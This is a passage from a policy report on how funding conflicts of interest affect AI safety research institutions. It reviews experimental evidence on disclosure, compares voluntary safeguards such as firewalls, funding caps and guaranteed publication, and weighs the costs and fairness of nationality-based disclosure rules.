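Disclosure raised the biased advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Guessers became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase. Their average guess was $3.35 below the advice without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure, a difference of $2.67. Advisers may have exaggerated to compensate for the scepticism they expected, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

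Later experiments show that the result depends on the setting. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel pressure to follow an adviser who disclosed a conflict, because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could choose privately. Readers of a think tank report can usually judge it privately, so they are under less of this pressure.

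Other experiments give more favourable or neutral results. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported a neutral result in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013).

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. Naming industry rather than a public agency as the funder roughly halved the doctors' odds of being more willing to prescribe the drug, even when the trial was rigorous. This shows that readers react to a funder's name, but they may discount good research along with bad.

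Leslie John and colleagues (2019) tested disclosure during peer review at a medical journal. For 1,480 manuscripts, they sent authors' conflict-of-interest statements to some reviewers but not others. The two groups gave almost identical quality scores on average. Reviewers may have judged the methods and correctly decided that the conflicts made no difference, or they may not have known how to use the information.

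None of these experiments involved AI safety or foreign governments. They suggest that a written disclosure at the top of a report is less likely to backfire than one an adviser makes personally, but also that readers cannot accurately correct for bias just because they know who the donor is. The strongest argument for disclosure may be that it gives institutions a reason to reject grant terms they would be embarrassed to publish.

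### Voluntary safeguards

Institutions can adopt stronger safeguards than the law requires. Those below address different parts of the five mechanisms of influence: choice of questions, hiring, avoidance, framing and publication.

| Safeguard | Mechanisms it can address | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised disclosure | Choice of questions, framing | Readers may not know how much to discount the findings |
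| Firewall | Choice of questions, hiring, publication | Staff still know who pays |
| Recusal | Choice of questions, hiring, publication | Too many conflicts can leave nobody to decide |
| Cap on one funder's share | Avoidance | Related funders can each stay below the cap |
| Guaranteed publication | Publication | Cannot help a project that never starts |
| Outside review | Framing, sometimes choice of questions | Reviewers may have the same funder or views |
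| Refusal | All five, from that funder | Can increase dependence on others |

Itemised disclosure lists each funder's name and the amount, dates, purpose and conditions of its funding. Epoch AI's donor list comes close, but it omits payments under contracts, which can matter more than donations. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI agreed not to disclose this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know.

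Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, later acknowledged that the organisation should have been more open and negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. The secrecy kept the people writing the problems from deciding whether they wanted to help OpenAI, and a yearly donor list would have come too late to inform that decision. An institution could prevent a repetition by refusing any contract that hides the client's identity from people doing the work.

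Firewalls work best when they cover early decisions. Britain's Alignment Project kept its research sponsors off the final assessment panel, but the sponsors had already shortlisted the proposals. A Gulf ministry that funded a similar programme could stay out of every grant decision and still exclude research on surveillance by limiting its call for proposals to research on hospitals.

Recusal is more practical when a single trustee has a competing interest than on a board like MBZUAI's, where most members have ties to Abu Dhabi's government, G42 or MGX. Anthropic's policy is that independent evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. This removes the conflict instead of leaving the evaluator to manage it, but Anthropic has found the policy hard to put into practice while it pays for the evaluations.

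A cap on one funder's share of income can make an institution less afraid to offend that funder. Suppose a safety nonprofit has $3 million from other sources, limits each funder to 20% of its income, and is offered $2 million by a ministry. Accepting the full $2 million would break the rule, because it would make up 40% of the nonprofit's income. The nonprofit could accept $750,000, which is 20% of the resulting $3.75 million.

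The nonprofit would also have to count related funders together. If the ministry, a sovereign wealth fund and a state-owned company of one country each gave $750,000, each would supply about 14% of the new total, and the state would supply 43% in all. The same rule should apply to philanthropists who give through several foundations. Few safety nonprofits could adopt such a cap immediately, given how much some of them depend on Coefficient Giving.

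A guarantee of publication needs a deadline for the sponsor's review, and it should cover unfavourable and inconclusive results. Under its first-round rules, the Alignment Project set restrictions case by case, which gives it flexibility with sensitive research but leaves applicants less certain.

Outside reviewers can check whether a summary matches the data, and they are most useful if they also see the original research plan. They could then notice, for example, that a team had promised to report a model's accuracy for migrants but published only the overall figure. They would still struggle to tell if a researcher had left migrants out of the plan because the ministry would object.

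Refusing a funder's money is the clearest protection against that funder's influence, but it can be incomplete. METR refuses donations from leading AI companies' employees but still relies on free access to those companies' models. A nonprofit that refused Gulf money and then relied entirely on one American donor would have replaced one conflict of interest with another. Refusing might still be right if the Gulf funder wanted something the American donor did not.

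For most safety nonprofits, the best combination would be itemised disclosure, a written right to publish and a reserve large enough to survive the loss of a major grant. Most conflict-of-interest policies do not mention reserves, but a reserve addresses the fear of losing funding that makes people avoid criticism. Reserves are hard to build because funders often prefer to pay for new research.

### The cost of disclosure and the problem of nationality

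Detailed reporting takes up a larger share of a small institution's budget than a large one's. Under Section 117, a university that receives $25,000 a month from a foreign donor must make 12 separate reports a year. A university can employ people to handle this, while a nonprofit with four researchers may have to give the work to one of them. FARA is more demanding, because registered agents must file regular updates and label some of the material they distribute.

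A small nonprofit could keep most of the benefit of disclosure by publishing an annual list of only those gifts above $10,000 or 5% of its income, whichever is lower. It would already have the information in its accounts. The harder problem is losing donors who want privacy, particularly those whose own governments might punish them.

Judge Chutkan took that danger seriously, writing in her October order that disclosure could harm the "safety of donors who live in politically repressive countries" (Christenson, 2026, *Education Department blocked from releasing list of foreign sources of funding*). But officials told Christenson that organisations, not individuals, had supplied the vast majority of the money. Naming ministries and state-owned companies while protecting vulnerable individuals would therefore preserve much of the public benefit at a much lower risk.

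It is harder to know how many donors disclosure would deter. Arnold points out that Cornell reported at least $3.6 billion in foreign gifts and contracts between 2015 and 2025 despite New York's disclosure law. This is good evidence that disclosure does not end foreign funding, but Cornell might have received more without the law. Disclosure might also deter more donors from giving to a new safety nonprofit, which has less to offer them than a famous university does.

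Rules based on nationality can focus attention on the wrong payments. In November 2026 the US government warned universities about $900 million from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, Russia and North Korea. That was about 10% of the $9 billion in foreign gifts and contracts that universities had accepted over the year, according to UA.News' *US informs universities about $900 million in foreign gifts and contracts*. A grant from an allied government to study its own AI company could create a more serious conflict of interest than a Chinese student's tuition.

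Scrutiny can also hurt researchers who have done nothing wrong. In 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineering professor at MIT, with concealing ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, but the harm would be serious even if the true share were much smaller.

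Foreign influence laws can threaten an institution's independence as well as protect it. Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes Executive Action* (2025) warned that the White House had signalled it would use FARA to investigate nonprofits and philanthropies with foreign ties. An AI safety group that criticised the American government might have more reason to fear such an investigation than a group that quietly helped a foreign ministry.

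A fairer rule would apply the same disclosure threshold to a Gulf ministry, a British agency, an AI company and an American billionaire. Institutions could then reserve closer review for grants whose funder has a direct stake in the findings, controls an important resource or can punish the researchers. Nationality would still matter in some of those reviews, because a government's laws affect what it can do to people living under them. But a researcher's citizenship would not be evidence of a conflict.
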